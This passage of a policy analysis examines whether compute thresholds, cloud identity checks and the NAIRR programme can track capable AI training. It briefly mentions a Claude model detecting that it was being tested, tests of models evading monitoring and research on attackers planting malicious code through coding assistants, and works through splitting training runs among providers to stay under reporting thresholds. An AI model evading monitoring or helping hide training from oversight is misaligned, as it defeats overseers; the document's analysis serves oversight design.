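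These times are probably too short for a university. Anthropic's methods are mostly its own, and an academic group benefits only from those that companies publish or leak, or that someone else rediscovers. The group would also need the data and the reinforcement learning tasks, of which Anthropic runs thousands. The formula also leaves out the failed and exploratory runs before the final training run, which cost much more than the final run itself. The table shows how quickly the barrier of raw computing power falls, and the other barriers may fall more slowly.

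The number of operations is not quite a fixed unit either, because chips take less time per operation when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov notes that older chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and sets no precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach 10²⁶ operations with half the chip time or less. This form of drift helps the regulator because it brings more training runs over the threshold.

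### Capability that a count of training operations misses

Reinforcement learning after pretraining has greatly improved models' abilities with little change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 with no change in loss. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores on its capability index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

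None of these comparisons includes the number of operations used for reinforcement learning. If that number was small compared with pretraining, reinforcement learning made the model much more capable while barely raising the total. If it was large, it brings a developer's total closer to SB 53's threshold, but a university that applies reinforcement learning to a downloaded model counts only its own operations.

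Smaller models are not necessarily safer. Kaplan reported automated alignment audits, which test for unwanted behaviour, of four Claude models that had received the same later training. According to 凤凰网, the smallest had the worst score, 3.19, and the largest had the best, 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Results from four models at one company are limited evidence, but they do not support a rule that treats small training runs as safe.

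A training threshold does not count the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and often does better when it can write more. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write ten million tokens of working, which the 5,000-chip cluster can do in one second. In practice, generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but such a cluster could still run a very large number of AI agents at once. Someone with a public allocation could use it this way for months without adding anything to a training total.

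The cluster's users need not train a model from scratch. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that in October 2026 the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall gap at about three months in early December. By either estimate, a university can download a model close to last spring's frontier capability and fine-tune it with too little compute for any training threshold to apply.

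For the next few years, downloading an open-weight model is probably a more important route from public compute to a capable model than training one from scratch, because it doesn't require a large grant, rare skills or much patience. So far there is little sign of harm on a scale that surveys can detect. Epoch AI found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. That finding covers only a few months, and for most of that time open-weight models had not yet reached Fable's level.

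### The forecast that more models would cross the threshold

Until recently, many people expected fixed thresholds to cover too many models rather than too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that growing training runs would push more and more models over thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The law firm Orrick likewise warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could widen the range of developers SB 53 covers. On this view, the threshold would eventually have to rise, or small firms and universities would face rules meant for the largest developers.

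Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep increasing training compute and put much of the increase into larger individual runs. They counted models by operations, so efficiency gains did not affect whether a model exceeded the threshold. Kaplan's argument is about capability and assumes that research keeps getting more productive. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its internal research. The developer would use its extra compute for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

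Both could turn out to be right. Suppose a company's largest run takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today and grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In two years its largest run takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the company over the threshold, as Kumar and Manning would predict. If efficiency meanwhile improves sixfold a year, anyone with the same methods can by then reproduce today's model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the 5,000-chip cluster less than a week.

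A fixed threshold can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. Over time, it covers more ordinary models from companies that can afford large training runs, while models as capable as last year's best need less and less compute and fall further below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the capable ones.

The disclosure counts against one version of the growth forecast. If a developer can stay at the frontier with 10²⁶ operations, it doesn't need the leading run Belfield expected for 2030, which would be two thousand times larger. Companies may still choose to train at that scale, because a bigger run with the same methods should produce a better model. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, fifteen times the threshold.

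### Training across scattered sites

Organisations with small clusters might also combine them. In ordinary training, chips exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is why large runs have needed one huge data centre or a few closely linked ones. Newer methods let each site work alone and exchange updates only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

The largest runs that independent groups have pooled in this way are still far smaller than those of the leading companies, which for now supports the view that frontier training will stay concentrated. The gap gives less assurance that training to a fixed level of capability will stay concentrated, because the efficiency gains in the table help pooled runs as much as any others.

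Three public clusters of 5,000 chips each, working together with no loss of efficiency, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. This would save as much time as a threefold efficiency gain, though slow connections between the clusters would reduce the saving. Each operator would know only about its own third of the run, and rules based on the size of a single cluster, like the customer checks in SB 1047, might not cover the run at all. Public operators can, however, ask applicants whether their work is part of a larger run elsewhere.

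Leading companies also spread training runs over several of their own data centres. This makes a run harder to recognise from satellite images or electricity use, but it does not add another developer for a regulator to watch.

### Lowering the threshold or adding other tests

Defenders of compute thresholds usually say they were only meant as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. One practical advantage is that a developer can work out how many operations a training run will use before starting it, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and a count of operations helps them do this.

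Missing a leading model is a more serious error for a first filter than catching too many models, because later tests can release the harmless ones but nobody will test the ones it missed. If Anthropic's account is right, the 10²⁶ threshold has begun to miss leading models.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains at sixfold a year, after which legislators would have to lower it again. It would also bring public clusters much closer to being covered by the law, since 5,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. What SB 53 would require of a university is an open question, and it would then start to matter in practice. The Department of Technology's call for public comments on the definitions closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

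Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which 凤凰网 lists as pretraining loss, general capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Kaplan objects to relying on loss alone partly because customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. To look worse on a capability test, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

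This is a good argument for testing commercial models, but it fits public compute less well, because a university group has no product to protect and no evaluators on staff. Somebody would have to pay for the tests and decide which projects needed them, and an obvious way to decide would be by how much compute each project used. So capability testing is likely to need a compute threshold anyway, at least for public clusters, although a much lower one than 10²⁶.

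California is considering rules that depend less on size. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces a state report that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The report also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown. These are only recommendations, and a standard for "all AI companies" would not automatically apply to a public university.

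Another reply is that the most capable models may still be above the threshold. Nesov considers a case where Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5 would then take 10²⁶ operations, and reproducing its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. If the serious dangers begin with models of that class, the present threshold is about right. But after one more threefold gain in efficiency, reproducing Fable 5 would take only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold.

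Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that needs only 10²⁶ operations to train its final model may use far more on the experiments that make such a small run possible. If so, the few organisations with the most compute will keep finding new methods first, and regulators could identify them for longer by the total compute they control, even when no single model crosses a threshold. Regulators would still miss groups that later adopt those methods.

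How quickly they arrive depends partly on whether developers publish those methods. backslashN applies the disclosure to Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share algorithmic advances openly. The plan assumes that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of those advances. If dangerous models fit on smaller clusters, either the inspectors have to watch many more sites or the sharing becomes risky sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Public compute programmes face a similar problem because many require the researchers they fund to publish their methods, which lowers the cost of training for everyone.

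## Identity checks on cloud customers in the United States

A compute threshold works only if someone counts the operations, and SB 53 leaves the counting to developers. An older proposal would give part of the job to the companies that rent out chips, by requiring them to identify their largest customers. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this as a rule in January 2024 but has not finalized it. In 2026 the federal government dealt directly with AI developers.

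### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

Banks have to establish who their clients are, keep records and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar checks for anyone who wants to rent a very large amount of AI compute:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into operations.
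2. It flags a customer who reaches 50 per cent of the threshold, and again at 80 per cent.
3. Before the customer passes the threshold, the provider collects identity details and checks them against official registers.
4. It compares the customer with a government list of high-risk signs and reports any match.
5. It keeps records, watches for changes in use, and cuts off a customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check.

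The duties would apply to providers with enough AI chips for a customer to reach the threshold. In 2023 that meant companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 14 million hours on an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it as algorithms improved.

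The customer would provide its registration papers, tax number and lists of directors and board members. It would also name everyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would describe in general terms what the compute was for.

Most of this information would stay with the provider. The provider would tell the government only about customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because they were on an American trade blacklist, had strong ties to a country of concern, could not explain their funding or requested much more compute than current leading models need. The provider would therefore keep records on a well-documented American company training an ordinary frontier model without reporting it to the government.

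Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall far below the threshold and a handful of AI developers to exceed it. That looks doubtful now that so much compute goes to inference, because a provider cannot easily distinguish inference from training by counting chip-hours. By the same arithmetic, a company that rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot would reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about ten months, unless the count restarted. How the chips are networked gives the provider a clue, but the scheme would probably cover many companies that train no models.

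Counting everything a customer rents also lets cloud providers notice some developers that California's SB 53 doesn't cover. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A developer whose final run takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be below SB 53's threshold, but might rent a total of 1.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁶.

### The gap in controls on chip sales

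Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls do not generally stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre outside China. Egan and Heim wanted identity checks partly to close this gap.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. The seller of a chip cannot see who uses it after resale or take it back, while a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time.

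For that reason they opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own supply. They proposed denying compute above the threshold to companies on the trade blacklist, and extending the restriction if new models proved dangerous.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, took up the idea of identity checks in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It based the rule on two executive orders. Donald Trump issued Order 13984 in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. Joe Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023, which introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, extended the policy to AI training.

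The rule's identity checks had no compute threshold. They covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers run their own software, so they would have applied to a small web server as well as a cluster of AI chips. Every American provider would have had to determine whether a new customer was a US person. For foreign customers and their owners, it would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, verify their identities, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

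The AI provisions would have required cloud providers to report within 15 days when they knew, or had strong reason to believe, that a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip and the customer's measures to prevent theft of the model. The Commerce Department was to define "large" later.

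The US government would have learned more about foreign training runs than under Egan and Heim's scheme, because providers would have reported every large one, whether or not it looked suspicious. Providers would not have reported American runs, which Biden's order relied on American developers to report themselves.

A civil fine could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the $520 million training run calculated earlier, the maximum would be more than $1 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

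Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A Trump administration notice (2025) records the revocation and still lists Order 13984 among the measures against foreign hacking. The identity checks therefore appear to have kept their legal basis, while the reports on AI training lost theirs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since. As of December 2026, American cloud companies apparently still have no general federal duty to identify who rents their AI chips.

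### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled items, including chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

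The bill does not itself require identity checks. The Commerce Department would first have to decide which items, customers and uses to control. But a provider that needs a licence to serve some foreign customers has to find out which customers those are, so the law could bring back much of the 2024 rule for AI chips.

The House and Senate versions of the bill differ. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from a policy institute, explains that the Senate text covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when they rent basic infrastructure, but not when they train a model through a managed service, where the provider runs more of the software. The House text appears to cover even finished software, which could give the department power over access to AI models. IAPS also cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise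 its supply of advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent.

The Remote Access Security Act was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), which said it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate after its introduction in 2024. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export controls to the defence bill, but these seem to have been separate proposals. In mid-November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the defence bill without chip controls in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). There is no sign that the Act had become law by early December.

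A weaker alternative is the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June. According to the news agency report *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Companies would have little to report if they had not asked customers to identify themselves.

### Would public compute be covered?

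Neither Egan and Heim nor the Commerce Department designed their checks for public programmes, so the answers depend on definitions.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | The 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| University supercomputer | Covered if a user could reach the threshold on it | Probably covered if it serves outside users |
| Federal laboratory | Covered if a user could reach the threshold on it | Unclear, but more likely if a contractor runs it |
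| Commercial cloud paid with public credits | Covered if large enough | Covered, and the programme might count as a reseller |
| Researcher in the United States | Checked only near the threshold | Exempt once the provider confirms US status |

A university fits the 2024 rule's definition of a US person, which includes any entity organised under federal or state law. The rule also covers "complimentary" services, so giving researchers free access does not exempt a university. A university could argue that it does not offer infrastructure as the rule defines it, because users of a shared supercomputer cannot install their own operating systems. The Commerce Department probably had not considered whether the rule covers universities, since it based its estimate of 25 to 1,837 affected firms on commercial cloud providers and telecommunications resellers.

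Federal laboratories are harder to classify. Companies and universities run many of them under contract, and these contractors are ordinary legal entities. The rule's definitions do not mention federal agencies, and the Commerce Department seems unlikely to fine the Department of Energy.

Public credits do not change a commercial cloud provider's duties. But a programme that buys cloud time and passes it on to researchers resembles a reseller, and the rule gave American resellers the same duties as providers. If the programme counted as a reseller, it would have to check foreign users itself. This might add little work for a body such as the National AI Research Resource, which already vets its applicants.

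Most academic users in the United States would have faced almost no scrutiny under the rule. It counted anyone located in the country as a US person, so a Chinese doctoral student in Michigan would have been exempt but a collaborator in Shanghai would not. Reports on AI training were also limited to foreign customers. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign firm partly by giving it computing credits, and must report the transaction if it has reason to believe the credits will pay for a large model of the relevant kind. The same reasoning would apply to public credits for a foreign laboratory.

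Public compute would have done little to weaken either the 2024 rule or Egan and Heim's scheme. The rule did not cover domestic researchers, wherever they got their compute. Egan and Heim's scheme makes no exception for Americans, but nearly all researchers' projects would be too small to trigger it. The grant of 500 chips for six months described earlier would reach only 15 per cent of the GPT-4-level threshold.

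### One project, several providers

Identity checks are less reliable when a customer splits a project among providers. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the developer splits the work, each provider sees only its own share, which can fall below the threshold.

| Providers used | Operations at each | Share of threshold | Result at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
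| One | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% | Identity check |
| Two | 6 × 10²⁵ | 60% | First warning, no check |
| Three | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Nothing |

With 10,000 H100s at each of three providers, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the developer would finish training in about 116 days if the sites could work together efficiently. Otherwise, the developer could train at one provider, save the unfinished model as a file and continue at the next. That would take nearly a year but would not need a fast connection between the sites.

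American banks have the same problem. They must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim note that Congress made this a crime. They think structuring is harder with AI because developers prefer one large cluster and usually have to negotiate in advance for thousands of chips. Methods for training across scattered sites have weakened this argument since 2023.

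Their main remedy is for providers to compare customers. Competition law may restrict this, so they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Heim and Egan's comment proposes starting with customers close to the threshold. In the three-provider example no customer is close, so the comparison would have to start much lower. If it covered everyone above 10 per cent of the threshold, the developer would need at least thirteen providers to stay hidden.

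Heim and Egan also suggest that providers tell the government every six months how much compute they sell to each region. These reports could show an unexplained rise in Chinese use, but not which customers were working on the same project. Both remedies would have to include public clusters, since a developer could otherwise run part of a project there without any commercial provider knowing.

### Objections to checking customers

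Privacy is a more serious problem for the 2024 rule than for Egan and Heim's scheme. The rule would have required cloud providers to collect information from ordinary customers to find out which were foreign, and then to record when and from where the foreign ones used their accounts. Egan and Heim's scheme would require more personal information, but from far fewer people. It would use billing records and would not let providers read a customer's code or data. This would protect trade secrets, but providers would have to rely on what customers say they are training.

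The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wanted providers to rely even more on the customer's word. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to accept customers' own statements about their AI models, so that providers wouldn't have to guess. But a developer willing to split a project among three clouds would probably also sign a false statement.

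Foreign customers, including those in allied countries, might leave American clouds to avoid American surveillance. Some companies gave the Commerce Department a similar warning about its proposed power to restrict foreign accounts. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive customers away by acting alone, and they recommend common standards with Europe, Japan and other partners, modelled on the international body that sets rules against money laundering. Such standards would take years to agree, and the 2024 rule was written without them. The rule excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, which spared some foreign customers the checks but left an obvious way around them.

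The cost of compliance favours large providers, though the Commerce Department's figures suggest that the advantage is small. By its estimates, a firm would spend about $11,000 to learn the rules and set up a programme, then between $10,500 and $82,000 a year, excluding work with foreign resellers. In the lower estimate, about $6,600 of the yearly cost does not depend on how many customers a firm has. A small cloud company would notice the expense but could probably afford it, and the rule let resellers adopt their supplier's programme. Costs could still grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

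A more fundamental problem is that companies such as Google own their data centres, so no outside provider checks who they are or what they are training. Egan and Heim suggest that companies with enough compute of their own could keep similar records, but acknowledge that this would probably need new legal authority. Without it, the checks would cover start-ups, foreign companies and universities that rent chips, but miss some of the developers most likely to train the largest models. They would also miss a public laboratory that trains a model on its own supercomputer. SB 53 avoids this problem by putting its duties on the developer, whoever owns the chips.

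### What Washington used in 2026

The federal government also turned to developers with a June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice, because the government had other ways to pressure developers. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

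Export control was one of those ways. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. IAPS reports that the department's letter required a licence to export or transfer the models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on existing controls on military and intelligence uses. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether those controls cover someone who only uses a model over the internet, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. The episode gives allied governments a more concrete reason to distrust American AI services than an identity form would.

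For AI chips, by contrast, the Commerce Department in March withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Neither early access nor a letter about a named model depends on cloud records, because the government already knows that the developer it approaches has a powerful model. This holds whether the developer trained the model in its own data centre, split the work among three clouds or used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can also test what the model does, which they could not learn from records of chip-hours.

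This approach works best with a few well-known companies that control access to their models. It is much less useful for finding unknown developers, which was the purpose of identity checks. It would also do little about a university group that trained a capable model on public machines and posted the parameters online, because an export order cannot recall copies already downloaded. The public programme that approved the group's application would have known about the project months earlier.

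## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives American researchers and teachers free use of AI chips, models and data. It mainly supports academic AI projects, which customer checks would mostly miss. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, leads it with 13 other agencies and 28 companies and non-profits. Applicants have to explain who they are and why they need the compute, but nobody has to check what the resulting model can do.

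### From a pilot to an operations centre

Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource in 2020, and a task force delivered a plan in January 2023. *NAIRR Pilot*, an NSF slide presentation, traces the pilot's launch to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which gave NSF 90 days to start it. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended making the resource permanent.

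The pilot, which began in January 2024, combines government-funded supercomputers with donations from companies. NSF lists $24 million of cloud computing from Nvidia, $20 million in credits from Microsoft, and up to $1 million in model access from OpenAI for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to Claude.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The centre will build a single website for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users, but it will not buy or run the main computers.

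### Does it have 5,000 H100s?

The usual estimate of the pilot's size comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *The NAIRR Pilot* adds up the peak speeds of the six computing resources available in April 2024 and gets 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 5,000 H100s. That conversion assumes about 750 trillion operations a second for each H100. At the 990 trillion that Sastry and colleagues use, the same machines equal about 3,800 H100s.

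The estimate, equivalent to 5,000 H100s, is also out of date. Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer, supplied 87.5 per cent of the total and was due to shut in October 2024. The other machines were equivalent to only about 630 H100s by CSET's conversion. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) still gave the figure of 5,000 in August 2025.

Newer machines have made up for part of the loss. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100s and close relatives across five systems as of January 2026. There are also about 900 A100s, the previous generation, which have about a third of an H100's peak speed, and more than a thousand older or slower chips. Together, these chips are equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s.

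Some commercial donations come on top of that. NSF announced a gift of a million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, equivalent to 114 chips running for a year. The chip maker Cerebras offered access to systems with a peak of up to 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than CSET's total, but without a stated number of hours.

Peak capacity exaggerates what researchers get, because the supercomputers also serve other users. By mid-2024 the pilot had allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations on the machines CSET could analyse, assuming they ran at full speed. That is less than ten days' work for the whole 3.77 × 10¹⁸ capacity. (CSET left out 750,000 chip- or node-hours that the programme had not assigned to a particular system.)

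The largest group of modern chips in the January list is the 608 in Vista, a supercomputer in Texas. A project that used all of them for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

### One application, from eligibility to final report

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, include a sample request that they call excellent. In it, a university team asks for 50,000 hours on graphics chips and 25,000 on another type of AI chip to train a new model and test different designs, in about 200 training runs.

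The team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, such as a university, a non-profit, a public agency or a start-up with a federal grant. Team members do not have to be American citizens unless a particular machine requires it. They must apply from an institutional email address.

The proposal is at most three pages long. It sets out the scientific goal, the methods, the models and datasets, and a calculation of the compute needed. It names every team member, including students, with their titles, affiliations and roles. It must also mention any restrictions on the project's code or data, such as export controls or medical privacy.

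At least two reviewers then read the proposal. They consider how well it fits the programme's priorities, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs these resources, how experienced the team is, and whether the compute estimate is justified. These criteria do not cover the harm the finished model could do.

A committee with a representative from every resource provider assigns successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or machine a team requested. Teams hear the decision within three months and get access one to three weeks later. They have up to a year to use the allocation and send short progress reports during that time. They must also submit a final report and make their results openly available.

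Applicants with small projects of up to three months can use a faster route. They fill in an online form, add one page if necessary, and get an answer within two weeks.

The checks on compute are surprisingly thorough. In another sample, a team requests 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 chip-hours, but the experiments it describes seem to need only a few thousand. Michael and Middelkoop criticise the request for this mismatch. They want to prevent waste, but comparing the compute requested with the experiments described could also expose someone who had understated a project's purpose. A commercial cloud provider has little reason to make this comparison for a paying customer.

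Reviewers measure computing in chip-hours, tokens or dollars, and the programme does not ask for a total number of operations. These units are easy to convert to operations if the type of chip is known. In the "excellent" sample, one training run takes about 500 hours on an A100. At 40 per cent of peak speed, all 200 runs would take about 4.5 × 10²² operations, less than a two-thousandth of 10²⁶.

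### Who holds the records

Information about a project ends up in several places.

| Information | How the programme gets it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Application lists the whole team | Pilot's allocation staff; the public sees the leader's name and affiliation |
| Purpose | Three-page proposal | Pilot's allocation staff and reviewers; the public sees an abstract |
| Compute awarded | Decision of the matching committee | Pilot's allocation staff; also public |
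| Compute used | Measurements on each machine | The machine's operator, which may be a company |
| Results | Progress reports, final report and publications | The programme, and anyone who reads the publications |
| Dangerous capabilities of the model | No required test | Nobody, unless the researchers test for them |

The pilot's staff maintain a database of allocated projects and report general statistics on use. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each resource has its own privacy and security arrangements. If Microsoft or Voltage Park supplies the chips, that company therefore probably has the most detailed record of when and how heavily they ran. The pilot's public terms set no common rule on how long to keep such records or who may ask for them.

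The shared database could help staff detect a project split between several providers, which is hard for commercial cloud companies to do. The programme lets a researcher have more than one active project, and lets a project use several sites if it needs to, for example to test methods of distributed training. Staff can see all those awards in one place. A split project would be harder to detect if colleagues at different universities applied separately, or if a team also used ACCESS, an NSF programme for scientific computing that allocates some of the same machines. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to keep their identity and affiliation up to date, so someone could compare the two programmes' lists of users, but neither programme appears to be required to do this.

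### The ethics review that the task force wanted

The 2023 plan was more ambitious about reviewing projects. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended regular training for users and an Ethics Advisory Board to help the organisation running the resource develop criteria for proposed research. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that the organisation should publish its ethics criteria and how it applied them.

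This review would have looked at privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A reviewer could have stopped a project that used people's medical records improperly, but would have had no particular reason to ask whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The task force also recommended the "Five Safes", a framework for research on sensitive data that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. In that framework, an output is safe if it does not reveal confidential information, so a model that gave expert advice on making a pathogen could pass.

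NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invites bids to run the resource's operations centre. The centre must set security requirements for users, partners and resources, and its leaders need experience in cybersecurity and research security (protecting research from theft and foreign interference). The call does not require an ethics board or an ethics review of projects. NSF suggests measuring success by the number of users, discoveries, patents and start-ups. It may create an advisory board later, but has not said that the board would deal with safety.

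The centre reports to an NSF programme office that may include staff from other agencies. Neither the call nor the pilot's terms require anyone to send findings about a model to a body responsible for AI safety. NIST, the federal standards agency, advises the pilot on risk management and testing, so it is a natural contact for such findings. However, its advisory role does not give it a right to see individual projects.

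The programme has given more attention to safety as a subject of research. Dillon (2024) reported that the first call for proposals was for work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", including testing and evaluation. A few months later, ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a notice from an Energy Department computing centre, listed AI safety among several fields, including cancer treatment and farming. The current priorities refer instead to "interpretability, security and trust".

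This research can help oversight directly. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another project gives researchers tools to study how large language models process information internally. Both make it easier for people outside the big companies to examine AI systems, as advocates of public compute hope. But studying someone else's model does not show whether another of the programme's projects has produced a dangerous one.

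Within 12 months of the award, the operations centre must give NSF a plan for managing allocations and user support, which separate pilot teams now handle. It could use the plan to change the rules by adding questions about dangerous capabilities to the application and arranging for NIST to see the answers.

The new centre's budget may discourage this. The task force budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running the resource, but the centre will get an average of $7 million. NSF still pays the pilot teams separately, so the real gap is smaller, but the centre has little to spare for work its contract does not require.

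### Security vetting at the Energy Department

The Energy Department's laboratories are stricter about who uses their computers. For example, the *Appropriate Use Policy* of the department's National Laboratory of the Rockies excludes citizens of countries including Cuba, Iran and North Korea from its high-performance computers. It also excludes people located there and companies acting on behalf of those countries. An Iranian doctoral student at an American university could meet NAIRR's general rules but could not use that laboratory's machines.

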